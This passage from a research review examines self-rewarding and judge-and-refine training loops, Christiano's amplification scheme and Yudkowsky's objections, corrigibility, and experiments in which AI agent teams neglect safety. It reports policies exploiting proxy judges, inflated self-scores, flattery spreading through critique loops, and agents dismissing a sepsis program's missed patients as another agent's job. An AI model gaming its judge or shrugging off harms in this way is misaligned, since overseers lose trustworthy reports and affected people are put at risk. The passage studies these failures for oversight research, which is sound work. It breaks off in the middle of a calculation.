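The model's judging also improved, mostly because of the human data. Training on the human-checked judging examples raised its agreement with human rankings by 13.6 percentage points, from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of learning from its own judgements added another 3 points in total, raising agreement to 80.4% after the first round and 81.7% after the second.

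Average answer length more than doubled, from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. AI judges tend to prefer longer answers, so part of the higher win rate may reflect length. Yuan and colleagues raised this possibility and expected the improvement to level off eventually.

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, suspected that the loop would stall because it trained the model to answer but not to judge. They added a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model compares two of its own judgements of the same answer and chooses the more accurate one. The model then learns from pairs of judgements as well as pairs of answers. To stop answers from getting longer, they contrasted the shortest answer scored near the top with the longest scored near the bottom.

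*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* trained Llama 3 8B for four rounds but trained its judging only in the first two. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, and its answers became only slightly longer. The earlier method from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* reached 35.5% with the same length control.

The evidence for better judging is weaker. On 170 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had ranked, the model's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 55.95% to 57.44%, a difference of fewer than three pairs. On pairs the model chose itself, agreement rose from 55.8% to 64.5%, but the older loop reached 64.4% without a meta-judge. Agreement with human rankings improved at first and then declined.

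Having the same model judge its own judgements also created a strong bias towards higher scores. The meta-judge preferred the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The model's average score for a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 out of 5 to more than 4.7, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones.

Later work found further signs of stagnation. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran Meta-Rewarding for three rounds in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*. The model's win rate barely changed on the harder of two benchmarks (27.7%, 27.0%, then 27.9%), but rose from 34.2% to 37.5% on the easier one.

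A judge can also be biased toward short answers. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes a judge that chose the shorter answer in 68% of the training pairs on which its verdicts agreed. The policy's answers became so short that the researchers rejected the model. Using pairs of almost equal length didn't solve the problem, because the judge preferred a conversational style, which tends to be brief. A correction for length therefore has to fit the particular judge, and it won't remove a preference that the developers haven't noticed.

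*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses self-judging mathematically. It defines an answer's reward as the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it, so training favours answers to which the model already gives high probability. This could make a model more consistent and help it use what it has learned, but the reward contains no new information about what people want.

Self-judging is also unreliable on tasks where a program can check the results. In *S³Gym* (2026), models play seven text games, estimate the value of their own moves and learn from the experience without seeing the real scores, which a program records. Training on this experience greatly improved performance in some games and severely worsened it in others. Recognising a good move was not enough for a model to learn a strategy that worked under stricter rules.

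### Mistakes that the judge and policy share

A judge's accuracy doesn't show whether it will catch a particular policy's mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that capable models tend to make similar mistakes, which makes them less useful as judges of each other.

Suppose a policy gets 20 of 100 questions wrong. A judge solves each question itself and approves the policy's answer if the two match. The judge also gets 20 questions wrong. For simplicity, assume that when both get a question wrong, they give the same answer.

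| Overlap between their mistakes | Answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 questions, as expected by chance | 68 | 4 | 16 |
| 15 questions | 90 | 15 | 5 |

Both judges are right 80% of the time. The one that makes the same mistakes as the policy looks better in use because it approves more answers and rejects fewer correct ones, but it catches less than a third as many errors as the other.

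A judge shares the most mistakes with the policy when the policy judges itself. This happened in the experiments on critiques of critiques, where the models' blind spots carried over into their criticism. A judge from another developer may share fewer mistakes with the policy, but models from different developers often learn from much of the same text.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when a judge rewarded wrong answers, those answers mostly stayed on the training questions and did not make the policy less accurate on new ones, though this finding was not statistically significant for one of the two policies. How readily the policy declined to answer did carry over, and it depended on how lenient the judge was. If the pattern holds, a judge's general standards may matter more than its individual factual errors.

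### Amplifying the judge itself

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied something close to an Amplify step to the judge. The model writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, so a simple program can't check them. Comparing final answers isn't enough either, because a proof can reach a true conclusion by faulty reasoning.

The judge, which they call a verifier, began with human labels. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for seriously flawed. The verifier learned to describe the problems in a proof and then give a score, with a reward of

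1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

The verifier could still give a bad proof the right score while describing flaws that didn't exist. The mathematicians therefore also rated the verifier's analyses, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier to check whether each reported flaw existed and justified the score. After they added this check to the reward, the average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed equally accurate. Part of the gain may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly, even if they aren't better.

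The researchers next trained a model to write proofs, with the verifier as judge. Before this, a model asked to prove a theorem and check its own proof tended to declare it correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes. They changed the reward so that 76% depended on the proof and 24% on how accurately the model assessed it, which meant the model got a higher reward for honestly reporting a flaw than for falsely claiming success.

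As the proofs improved, their mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training data. The researchers produced it in three steps.

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each reported flaw several times and decides by majority.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive this check, the proof gets that score. If no reported flaw survives in any analysis, it gets a 1. Uncertain cases go to an expert or out of the data.

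The next verifier trains on these labels, so it learns to find in one attempt what the previous verifier needed many attempts to find. In the original scheme's notation, this is roughly V[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(V[n])), where V is the verifier. In the last two iterations, the automatic labels completely replaced human ones. The researchers say the automatic labels matched expert judgement well, but don't give a figure.

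Repeated checking is powerful if the verifier has some chance of detecting a flaw. If it detects a subtle flaw 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of 64 independent analyses finds it is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or 99.9%. But if it never detects a certain kind of flaw, 64 analyses are no better than one, so the procedure labels the flawed proof as perfect and the next verifier learns to approve that kind of flaw.

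Mathematicians graded the finished model's best competition proofs, so these results don't depend on the verifier. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. It considered up to 64 proofs at once, with 64 analyses of each, which took a great deal of computation.

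DeepSeekMath-V2 meets two of the overseer's requirements fairly well. Extra checking lets the verifier judge proofs that it couldn't judge in a single attempt, and each new verifier starts from a model that has learned both to write proofs and to check them. Human judgement comes from the rubrics and the mathematicians' early scores. That may be enough in mathematics, where experts largely agree on what counts as a gap in a proof, but it is less likely to be enough for a transit plan, which depends on value judgements that checking can't settle.

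### Refreshing the judge with an expert's critiques

Some tasks have neither correct answers nor agreed standards, but an expert can still judge a limited number of attempts. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied how to use that expert's time efficiently. One policy, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories, and another, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, planned first experiments for research projects in AI alignment. The experts were stronger models, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. They critiqued each attempt in detail and scored it out of 100.

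Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. This is the arrangement with a fixed stronger judge, and it required on the order of 100,000 expert evaluations. After further training, the policies began to produce nearly the same output every time, so the researchers chose a stopping point by hand. They treated the gain up to that point as the most that training could achieve and measured other methods by the share of it they recovered:

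share recovered = gain with the method ÷ gain with the expert's scores

To test a fixed judge of similar strength, the researchers used a copy of the policy as a proxy judge and gave it the same grading instructions as the expert. The expert's scores rose at first and then fell within a few hundred steps, while the proxy's scores kept rising. The researchers had the expert check the policy every 50 to 100 steps and kept the last version before the decline. Even with these checks, training recovered only 8% of the possible gain for Qwen3-8B (about 3 points) and 39% for Haiku 4.5 (about 7 points).

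To refresh the proxy, they paused training at intervals and had the expert critique new attempts by the current policy. They then fine-tuned the proxy on the expert's critiques and scores, and resumed training the policy with it. They also tried leaving the proxy's parameters unchanged and instead giving it a better rubric based on the critiques. The figures in brackets show how many times fewer expert evaluations each method needed than direct training.

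| Method | Qwen3-8B | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed proxy | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy with new rubrics | up to 35% (50 times fewer) | about 35% (30 times fewer) |
| Proxy fine-tuned on fewer critiques | about 80% (up to 20 times fewer) | 100% (10 times fewer) |
| Proxy fine-tuned on more critiques | 100% (3 times fewer) | 100% |

Giving the proxy better instructions was not enough. For Haiku 4.5, rewriting the rubric did no better than keeping the original prompt, and for both policies nearly all the benefit came from the first rewrite. Showing the proxy a few examples of the expert's grading mostly failed too. Once a policy had learned to exploit the proxy, new instructions did little to change how the proxy judged the policy's latest work.

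The content of the critiques made a large difference. A proxy trained only on the expert's scores agreed with the expert right after each update, but the policy exploited it again within 200 steps. A proxy trained on the critiques without the scores did as well as one trained on both, at least with the smaller amount of data. A score only rates one story, while a critique also includes reasons that the proxy can apply to stories it hasn't seen.

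The gain also depended on which attempts the expert had seen. The researchers trained fresh copies of the policy, each with a proxy from a different stage of the story experiment. The proxy that had learned only from the original policy's stories did not recover the full gain, while proxies that had also learned from later stories did, even though all of them agreed about equally well with the expert at the beginning. This is direct evidence for the third requirement, that an overseer has to improve along with the learner.

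### What people would have to supply

Replacing the expert model with people would still take a lot of work. Small amounts of fine-tuning made the proxy agree less with the expert, so even the successful version that used the fewest expert critiques started with 3,000 and added 1,500 at each update. If a person took ten minutes over each critique, the first batch alone would take 500 hours.

Shorter explanations may be enough for some purposes. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) used self-distillation to train judges to reason as if they had seen the one- or two-sentence reasons people gave for their preferences. On subjective tasks, these judges were 2 to 9 points more accurate than judges trained only on which answer people preferred. On objective tasks such as maths, the two methods did about equally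 well. This is probably because subjective judgments depend heavily on which criterion the judge applies, and the person's reason usually names it.

People can also focus on the cases that are hard for a judge. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes VeriFine, a method that revises the judge's rubric when the policy stops improving and has human experts settle disagreements. On driving questions, the judge's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.85, and the policy's score rose from 68 to 83.

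Other methods update the standard without consulting anyone. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains a model to write new rubrics when the old ones no longer distinguish between the policy's answers, while the judge that applies them stays fixed. In Mutual-Taught, the reward model is trained to prefer the updated policy's answers to the previous version's, except where it confidently prefers the older answer. This kept the reward model up to date with the policy, whose length-adjusted win rate rose from 23.1% to 54.1% in two rounds. But the method assumes that each round of training improved the policy. If the policy had learned to flatter the landlord, the new emails would train the reward model to prefer flattery.

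An expert could catch that change, provided the expert is still better than the policy at the task. Ye and Benton ensured this by using much stronger models as experts. They deliberately studied tasks that people can still evaluate but give too little feedback on, so their results address the quantity of supervision rather than its difficulty. They tested only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method, and used AI experts, whose preferences are simpler than a person's. In the plan-writing experiment, the policy and the expert were both Claude models, so a mistake they shared would not have lowered the score.

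## Do the model, its critic and its judge stay aligned when combined?

A system built from aligned models is not automatically aligned, so premise 1, that amplification preserves alignment, needs more support than evidence that each part behaves well. The best-known objection to this premise concerns the vast tree of copies in Christiano's original scheme and mostly doesn't apply to a loop of a few calls, but loops have other problems. A judge that shares the author's working history can give rising scores to text that people find no better, and AI agents in a team often ignore safety problems that a single agent would fix.

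### The case for premise 1

The case that the team stays aligned rests on Cotra's point that each copy still decides as a human assistant would, and on the human, H, who gives the team its purpose. A harmful aim would have to come from somewhere, but a copy that compares the costs of two bus depots has no reason to pursue anything else. If its answer looks odd, H can ask another copy to check it.

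*Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), a summary that Christiano endorsed as reasonable, gives an example of how groups of agents that each mean well could together work towards something their operator doesn't want. The operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue, and one group proposes more views as a subgoal. Another group pursues the subgoal without understanding its purpose, and ends up counting every view three times.

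Zhu lists two partial remedies. Reliability amplification combines agents that are usually right into a group that is almost always right. A majority vote can do this if the agents' mistakes are independent. Security amplification reduces the number of inputs, such as strangely compelling arguments, that could make the whole group behave unpredictably. Zhu still describes whether amplification preserves alignment as an open question.

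### Yudkowsky's challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He used the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person in a room who knows only English and follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. The room as a whole can hold a conversation in Chinese, but the person inside can't use it to order the food they like. Yudkowsky argued that the members of a system likewise can't make it act on their good intentions if they don't understand what it is doing.

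Christiano described people who each work for one day, pass messages to one another and never see the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" and asked how it could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that requires calculus. Each worker starts the day knowing arithmetic and might understand algebra by the evening. Even if the bureaucracy did invent the technique, no worker could tell whether the bureaucracy was using it for good or evil.

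Yudkowsky's second objection was that a trained model is never an exact copy of a person. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original, but the safety of an inexact copy depends on how it differs. A copy that is only slightly less clever would probably be safe, but one that merely passes for human could have any flaw that a human examiner can't detect. Yudkowsky compared this to testing a program that solves Rubik's cubes. The test can show that the program solves them, but not that it does nothing else, such as secretly using the computer's memory to send phone signals.

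Small departures from alignment also might not cancel out. Yudkowsky imagined a bureaucracy that passes around a quadrillion messages, where an attacker could corrupt the output by changing a billion of them, or one in a million. Random checks would easily miss these changes. Because each new model imitates a team of earlier imitations, alignment would also have to survive repeated imperfect copying.

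Christiano accepted that these difficulties were real and that aligned agents can together carry out misaligned optimisation, but he denied assuming that aligned parts make an aligned whole. In his view, misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, or processes that search hard for something other than what people want. He hoped to build weak agents without such processes, combine them without introducing new ones, and repeat. Imperfect copies might then make many mistakes, but these would reduce the team's ability without giving it a harmful aim. To find hidden flaws, he wanted a smarter overseer with access to the weaker model's reasoning, and methods for improving behaviour in the worst cases. He considered both hard problems.

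They disagreed mainly about whether people can divide difficult thinking into small pieces without introducing a dangerous search. In the comments on the post, one reader thought that 100,000 scientists working for a week each could replace one scientist working for a year. The reader argued that scientists with only ten minutes each would become like transistors in a computer that none of them understood. Christiano was optimistic that people could learn to divide such work and hoped for good demonstrations within one or two years. Two years later, he wrote that these had not appeared and that progress was much slower than he had hoped.

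### Preserving corrigibility

Christiano's reply also depends on which property the team has to preserve. If it had to preserve human values exactly, small errors would be a serious threat. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he argued for aiming at corrigibility instead, which tolerates more error. A corrigible system helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed about what it does and remain in control. A system with only a rough idea of what people want can still predict that they don't want it to lie to them and that they want it to turn off when they press the off button.

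Christiano expected a corrigible system to correct small errors in its own corrigibility. A system that has slightly wrong values and wants to keep them will pass them on to any system it helps to build. A corrigible system may also misunderstand its overseer, but it knows that the overseer would want it to understand better, so it helps to fix the error. He compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small step to the side does little harm, rather than along a balance beam. A team's values could drift as the team became more capable, but it would keep trying to correct the drift as long as it stayed corrigible.

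Zhu applies this to long chains of delegation. If 100 well-meaning assistants pass on an instruction one after another, the last may receive a badly distorted version. Corrigible assistants would ask for clarification whenever they were unsure what the overseer would approve of.

This argument is informal, and Christiano acknowledged that learned corrigibility could fail in unfamiliar situations. He also discussed a worry, which he attributed to Yudkowsky, that a principle that works in a weak system could produce extreme behaviour when a more intelligent system reconsiders it. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026), earlier research had not specified any goals that are both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. The paper proposes a way to construct a corrigible version of nearly any goal.

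Developers can adopt Christiano's training loop without this aim. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) describes two separate foundations of his work, agents that do only what their supervisors would want and the algorithm that was supposed to produce them. The judge-and-refine loops described so far mostly use only the algorithm. Their critics must comment and their judges must choose, even when the right answer depends on something only the user knows. If the revised email to the landlord threatens to withhold rent, neither model can ask the tenant whether that is acceptable. The training process for DeepSeekMath-V2 does allow a little outside input, since it sends some uncertain proofs to an expert. But the developers built this in as a rule, so it doesn't show that the model would seek correction on its own.

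### A vast tree and a loop of a few calls

The Chinese room objection applies only weakly to a loop in which every call receives the whole question and the whole answer, because such a loop is unlikely to produce a plan that none of its calls could understand. The loop avoids this problem largely because it lacks the extra power that the tree was meant to provide.

Rare failures are also a smaller problem in a short loop than in a large tree. If each call has an independent 0.1% chance of going badly wrong, about 1% of ten-call loops will contain at least one failure, compared with almost every tree of 10,000 calls. Many of these failures would do no damage, because another call might catch them.

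Tendencies that the calls share are a problem even in the shortest loop. Suppose 20% of a model's first emails flatter the landlord. The critic likes a warm tone, so 30% of the revisions do. For simplicity, assume that whether a revision flatters doesn't depend on the draft. When only one of the two emails flatters, the judge chooses it 60% of the time. Both emails flatter in 6% of cases and exactly one does in 38%, so the share of chosen emails that flatter is

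6% + 0.6 × 38% = 28.8%

The author, critic and judge each have only a mild preference for flattery, but one pass makes it almost 50% more common. A judge that chose the plainer email 60% of the time would reduce the share of flattering emails to 21.2%, nearly cancelling the critic's effect. Small biases can therefore cancel out, but developers can't expect this when one model fills all three roles.

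A loop also searches, because it produces several answers and keeps the ones the judge rates highly. Christiano acknowledged in the 2018 discussion that a brute-force search for solutions might find one that attacks the process evaluating them. This is unlikely with only two emails to choose from, but more likely with many candidates. Training against the judge adds much stronger pressure and can lead to over-optimisation.

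### When the judge's score rises and the essay doesn't improve

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, showed that a judge and author can drift away from human opinion without any training. They had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 revise 23 personal essays from college applications five times each, with the same model acting as both author and judge. The judge gave written feedback and a score from 1 to 10, using a rubric that covered grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style. The author then used the feedback to rewrite the essay.

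The researchers recruited 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays with the same rubric. Three people rated each essay, and nobody saw more than one version from the same series. A second copy of the model, called the offline judge, also scored each essay without seeing the earlier versions or feedback.

GPT-3.5 and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. Over successive revisions, GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human ones and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last revision. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both sets of scores kept rising. On the other criteria, the human scores either stopped rising after the first revision or eventually fell.

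Being the same model can explain at most part of why the author and judge exploited the same shortcuts, though Pan and colleagues suggest it as the reason. The offline judge was also the same model, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The judge's access to the conversation seems to have mattered more. To test this, the researchers varied whether the author and judge each saw one or three earlier rounds. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was clear when both saw the same number of rounds, and larger with three rounds than with one. When one saw more rounds than the other, the gap was not statistically significant.

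GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the human scores for its later essays rose. A more capable model may be less prone to the problem, although comparing only two models can't separate the effect of size from that of other differences. Both models are old, and 23 essays is a small sample.

Later studies have found similar problems, although none of those below repeats the essay experiment exactly. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that mistakes left in a model's context make its later attempts worse. The accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI reasoning model, gradually declined as it refined its answers, whereas the accuracy of majority voting among separate answers steadily improved. This supports judging, and perhaps rewriting, in a fresh context. But a fresh context isn't enough once training begins. The judges in Wang's maths experiments saw only the problem and the solution, and policies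 still learned to exploit them.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a closer parallel with training. Over five rounds, a model's scores for its own answers stayed near 0.9 out of 1, while its accuracy on new questions barely changed. A control experiment with the same data and training method rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval. Accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's scores stayed about the same, so the inflation came from training against the judge. The effect was weaker for a Llama model that initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, compared with 65% for the main Qwen model.

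Some rises in a judge's score reflect real improvement. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that model reviewers gave research papers higher scores after models revised them. Human annotators compared 22 original papers with their revisions and found that the revisions had dealt with 81 of the 174 problems that rewriting could fix. But the reviewers still rejected some kinds of human-written paper after several revisions, including audits of bias and studies of how models fail. If a loop used these reviewers to select training data, it could teach a model to avoid such subjects.

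Whether models are lenient toward their own work is less clear. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that models revise others' answers more often than their own, and that this gap is much larger in models than in people. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own drafts. A program first confirmed that each draft broke an instruction and that the proposed edit fixed it. Models rejected these edits about as often when they had written the draft as when they hadn't. The experiment was too small to rule out a difference of less than about 13 percentage points. Its result also may not carry over to qualities such as a distinctive voice in an essay, which is much harder to verify than compliance with a formatting rule.

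### Teams that behave worse than one agent

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests premise 1 more directly by comparing single agents with teams of agents that use the same model, on the same 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams were better at achieving business goals but followed ethical standards less well. Agents working on narrow subproblems overlooked ethical limits on the whole project, and aligned agents failed to correct misaligned ones.

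Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause and tried to fix it. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Meeting both requirements was impossible because the budget allowed for treating at most 14 patients, which would miss at least half of the sepsis cases.

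Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager split it among eight programmers who couldn't message each other. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The difference was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's ability or from its results on another task.

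Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to ignore it, excuse it or call it another agent's job.

The researchers tried several remedies. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, whether the reviewers were specialists, fellow programmers or the manager. Telling reviewers to consider the whole system's safety didn't solve the problem, nor did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall.

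Having the manager name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The table shows the average improvement over an ordinary team on the sepsis task, in percentage points of cases caught. The last column shows how much of the improvement remained after the researchers accounted for whether any agent tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

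| Arrangement | Improvement | Improvement left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Those three behaviours account for most of the benefit of a safety lead but almost none of the benefit of the document. The document probably made each programmer more cautious. This is reasonable evidence for diffusion of responsibility, though not proof. The AI model that labelled the agents' behaviour knew how each run had turned out, although it had to support its labels with quotations. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

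### How similar are these teams to a critique loop?

The sepsis team is closer to Christiano's original scheme than to a judge-and-refine loop, because a manager divides the work and each programmer concentrates on one part. Shen and colleagues identify this kind of division as one source of the problem, so their result is a warning about decomposition, which most current loops don't use. But the manager is also a model, and the researchers' remedies worked by giving one team member responsibility for the whole, the role Christiano intended for H.

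In a critique loop, each call usually receives the complete answer, and the author often isn't told that a critic will read it, so it has less reason to leave a problem for someone else. But the instructions can still divide responsibility. In the landlord example, the developers might ask the critic about clarity, tell the author to fix whatever the critic mentions, and give the judge a rubric about tone and completeness. If the email threatens to withhold rent where that is illegal, none of the calls has been told to check for it. Mutual review failed in the team experiments, which suggests that adding another critic with equally narrow instructions might not help.

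The consequences also differ, because a sepsis program that misses patients does harm as soon as a hospital uses it, whereas a bad email in the training data harms nobody directly. Developers can inspect a sample and remove any bad emails they find before training, and one bad example among thousands may have little effect. A fault that appears throughout the data is more serious, because the new model can learn it and repeat it when no critic or judge is there to catch it.

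Constitutional AI's written principles are already something like the safety document. A final reviewer could act as the safety lead if it saw the tenant's request and the finished email, and could reject the email for reasons that aren't in the rubric. Srinivasan and colleagues' safety lead used the same model as the rest of the team, so a model could perhaps do this job. But their lead could run the program on synthetic patient records with known diagnoses and count the cases it missed. A reviewer of emails has no such test for flattery, and giving it more authority won't help if it favors flattery as much as the model that wrote the email.

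## Does it matter how the refined answers are trained back into the model?

The training method affects how fast a judge's mistakes spread and which habits the new model picks up, so it bears on premise 2 of Christiano's argument, that distillation preserves alignment as long as the expert is smart enough. In a single round, imitating the answers a judge chooses usually changes a model less than maximising the judge's score, which makes imitation the more cautious option. This advantage shrinks as developers select answers more strictly or repeat the step. Imitation can also make a model worse even when the answers are correct, or give it traits that nobody can find in the training data.

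### Four training objectives

In the example of the tenant's email, the developers have the request x, the draft, the critic's comment c and the revision, which the judge prefers to the draft. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the policy answers x with y, and let π₀ be the policy before training.

The simplest method is to fine-tune on the selected revisions. Training maximises the average of

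log π(y⁺ | x)

where y⁺ is the answer the judge chose. Each chosen answer becomes more probable, and the policy learns nothing about the rejected answer or how narrowly it lost. Refine-n-Judge does this once. Repeating it with answers selected from the newest model is expert iteration.

DPO also uses the rejected answer, y⁻, which here is the draft. It minimises the average of

−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

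where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) and a smaller β lets the policy move further from π₀. This quantity, the loss, falls when the revision gains probability relative to the draft. Suppose β is 0.5. If the revision becomes twice as probable and the draft half as probable, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.41. It falls by exactly the same amount if the revision becomes half as probable and the draft an eighth as probable. DPO can therefore fit the judge's ranking while making the preferred email rarer, and the lost probability goes to emails the judge never saw.

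With a reward model, written r(x, y), the developers use reinforcement learning, often an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to maximise

average r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

over answers that the policy writes itself. The KL divergence is the average of log(π / π₀) over those answers. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed and grows as the policy moves away from where it started, so β sets the price of moving. If training fully succeeds, the result is

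π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO comes from the same equation. Solving it for r gives the reward that a policy's probabilities imply, and Z(x) cancels out when two answers to one prompt are compared, so DPO can fit the judge's rankings directly. In theory both methods can reach the same policy. In practice DPO usually learns from a fixed set of pairs, while PPO keeps trying new answers and can find ones that the reward model overrates.

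Self-distillation needs no score. The policy writes an answer y from the request alone. A copy of the same model that has also read the critique c then gives its probabilities for each next token, and training minimises

Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, c, y₍<t₎) )

where y₍<t₎ is the answer up to token t. The developers hold the copy, or teacher, fixed while they compute each update. In plain terms, the policy learns to write as it would if it had read the critique.

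This version, with the policy's probabilities first, is called reverse KL. It heavily penalises the policy for producing text that is very unlikely under the teacher, but only lightly penalises a loss of variety. If the teacher is equally likely to open the email in two ways and the policy always uses one of them, the reverse KL is only log 2, or about 0.69. The forward KL, which swaps the two distributions, would be infinite.

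| Method | What the policy copies | Who writes the answers used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The judge's chosen answers | The judge-and-refine loop |
| DPO | The judge's rankings of pairs | Usually the loop |
| Reward model and PPO | Whatever maximises the predicted score | The current policy |
| Self-distillation | The model's own behaviour after reading a critique | The current policy |

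The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls learning from externally supplied answers off-policy and learning from the model's own answers on-policy. Off-policy training can teach behaviour that the model would rarely produce by itself, while on-policy training corrects the mistakes it actually makes. For example, a model fine-tuned on polished emails may never be shown how to recover after opening with an apology, but self-distillation gives it guidance from that point on.

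### Is imitation safer than maximising a reward?

The commenter on *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* who calculated that A[n] imitates 2ⁿ − 1 people thought the scheme was safe if each model imitates the team before it, but unsafe if the team instead supplies a reward for the next model to maximise. Another commenter described the overseer as a passive template in the first case and an active source of ratings in the second.

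In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter defend the related view that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, and they reply to six arguments that such learners might. Most of those arguments depend on claims about a subroutine inside the imitator. But even if Cohen and Hutter are right, an imitator's behavior still depends on what it imitates, so a model that copies a careful person may behave differently from one that copies text chosen by a flawed judge.

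Christiano never committed to the version these commenters consider safe, since he and his colleagues expected many applications to use learned rewards. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) centres on learning a reward function from feedback and then training an agent on it.

William_S (2019) argued in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* that the two versions differ less than they seem to. In William_S's imitation version, the amplified system scores many possible answers and the model learns to give the best one. In the reinforcement learning version, the model proposes an answer, and training changes that answer's probability in proportion to its score. With perfect distillation and unlimited computing power, both produce the highest-scoring answer.

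Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that William_S's imitation version was really a form of reinforcement learning, since true imitation would ask the amplified system for its answer and copy that. Wei Dai, another commenter, similarly argued that if the amplified system limits its search for safety reasons, an imitator should copy the limited search. William_S answered that the person being imitated is free to search through all the answers, and that forbidding this might make the system much less capable.

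The disagreement is therefore about how much searching happens inside the Amplify step. A judge-and-refine loop always includes some searching, so fine-tuning on its results is closer to William_S's imitation version than to Shah's.

Wei Dai also worried that a long training run would eventually find an answer that exploits a weakness in the overseer. William_S agreed and thought imitation had the same problem. The overseer might be able to use more compute on each new answer as the search went on, or reject many answers that were probably good to avoid accepting a bad one. William_S said both ideas still needed to be worked out.

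In the same discussion, Christiano wrote that he usually mentions reinforcement learning as the intended method of distillation. Even for imitation, he tended to have in mind methods that infer a reward from the expert's behaviour and then maximise it. Premise 2 therefore supports the scheme as he usually described it only if it also holds for reward maximisation.

### How a flawed answer spreads

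A small calculation shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose 1% of a model's emails have a flaw, such as a false claim that the landlord has already broken the law, and the judge always rates these emails 3 points above the others. In one round of best-of-two imitation, the model writes two independent emails, the judge picks one, and a new model learns to imitate the chosen emails perfectly. A sound email is chosen only if both are sound, so the new share of flawed emails is

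1 − 0.99² = 1.99%

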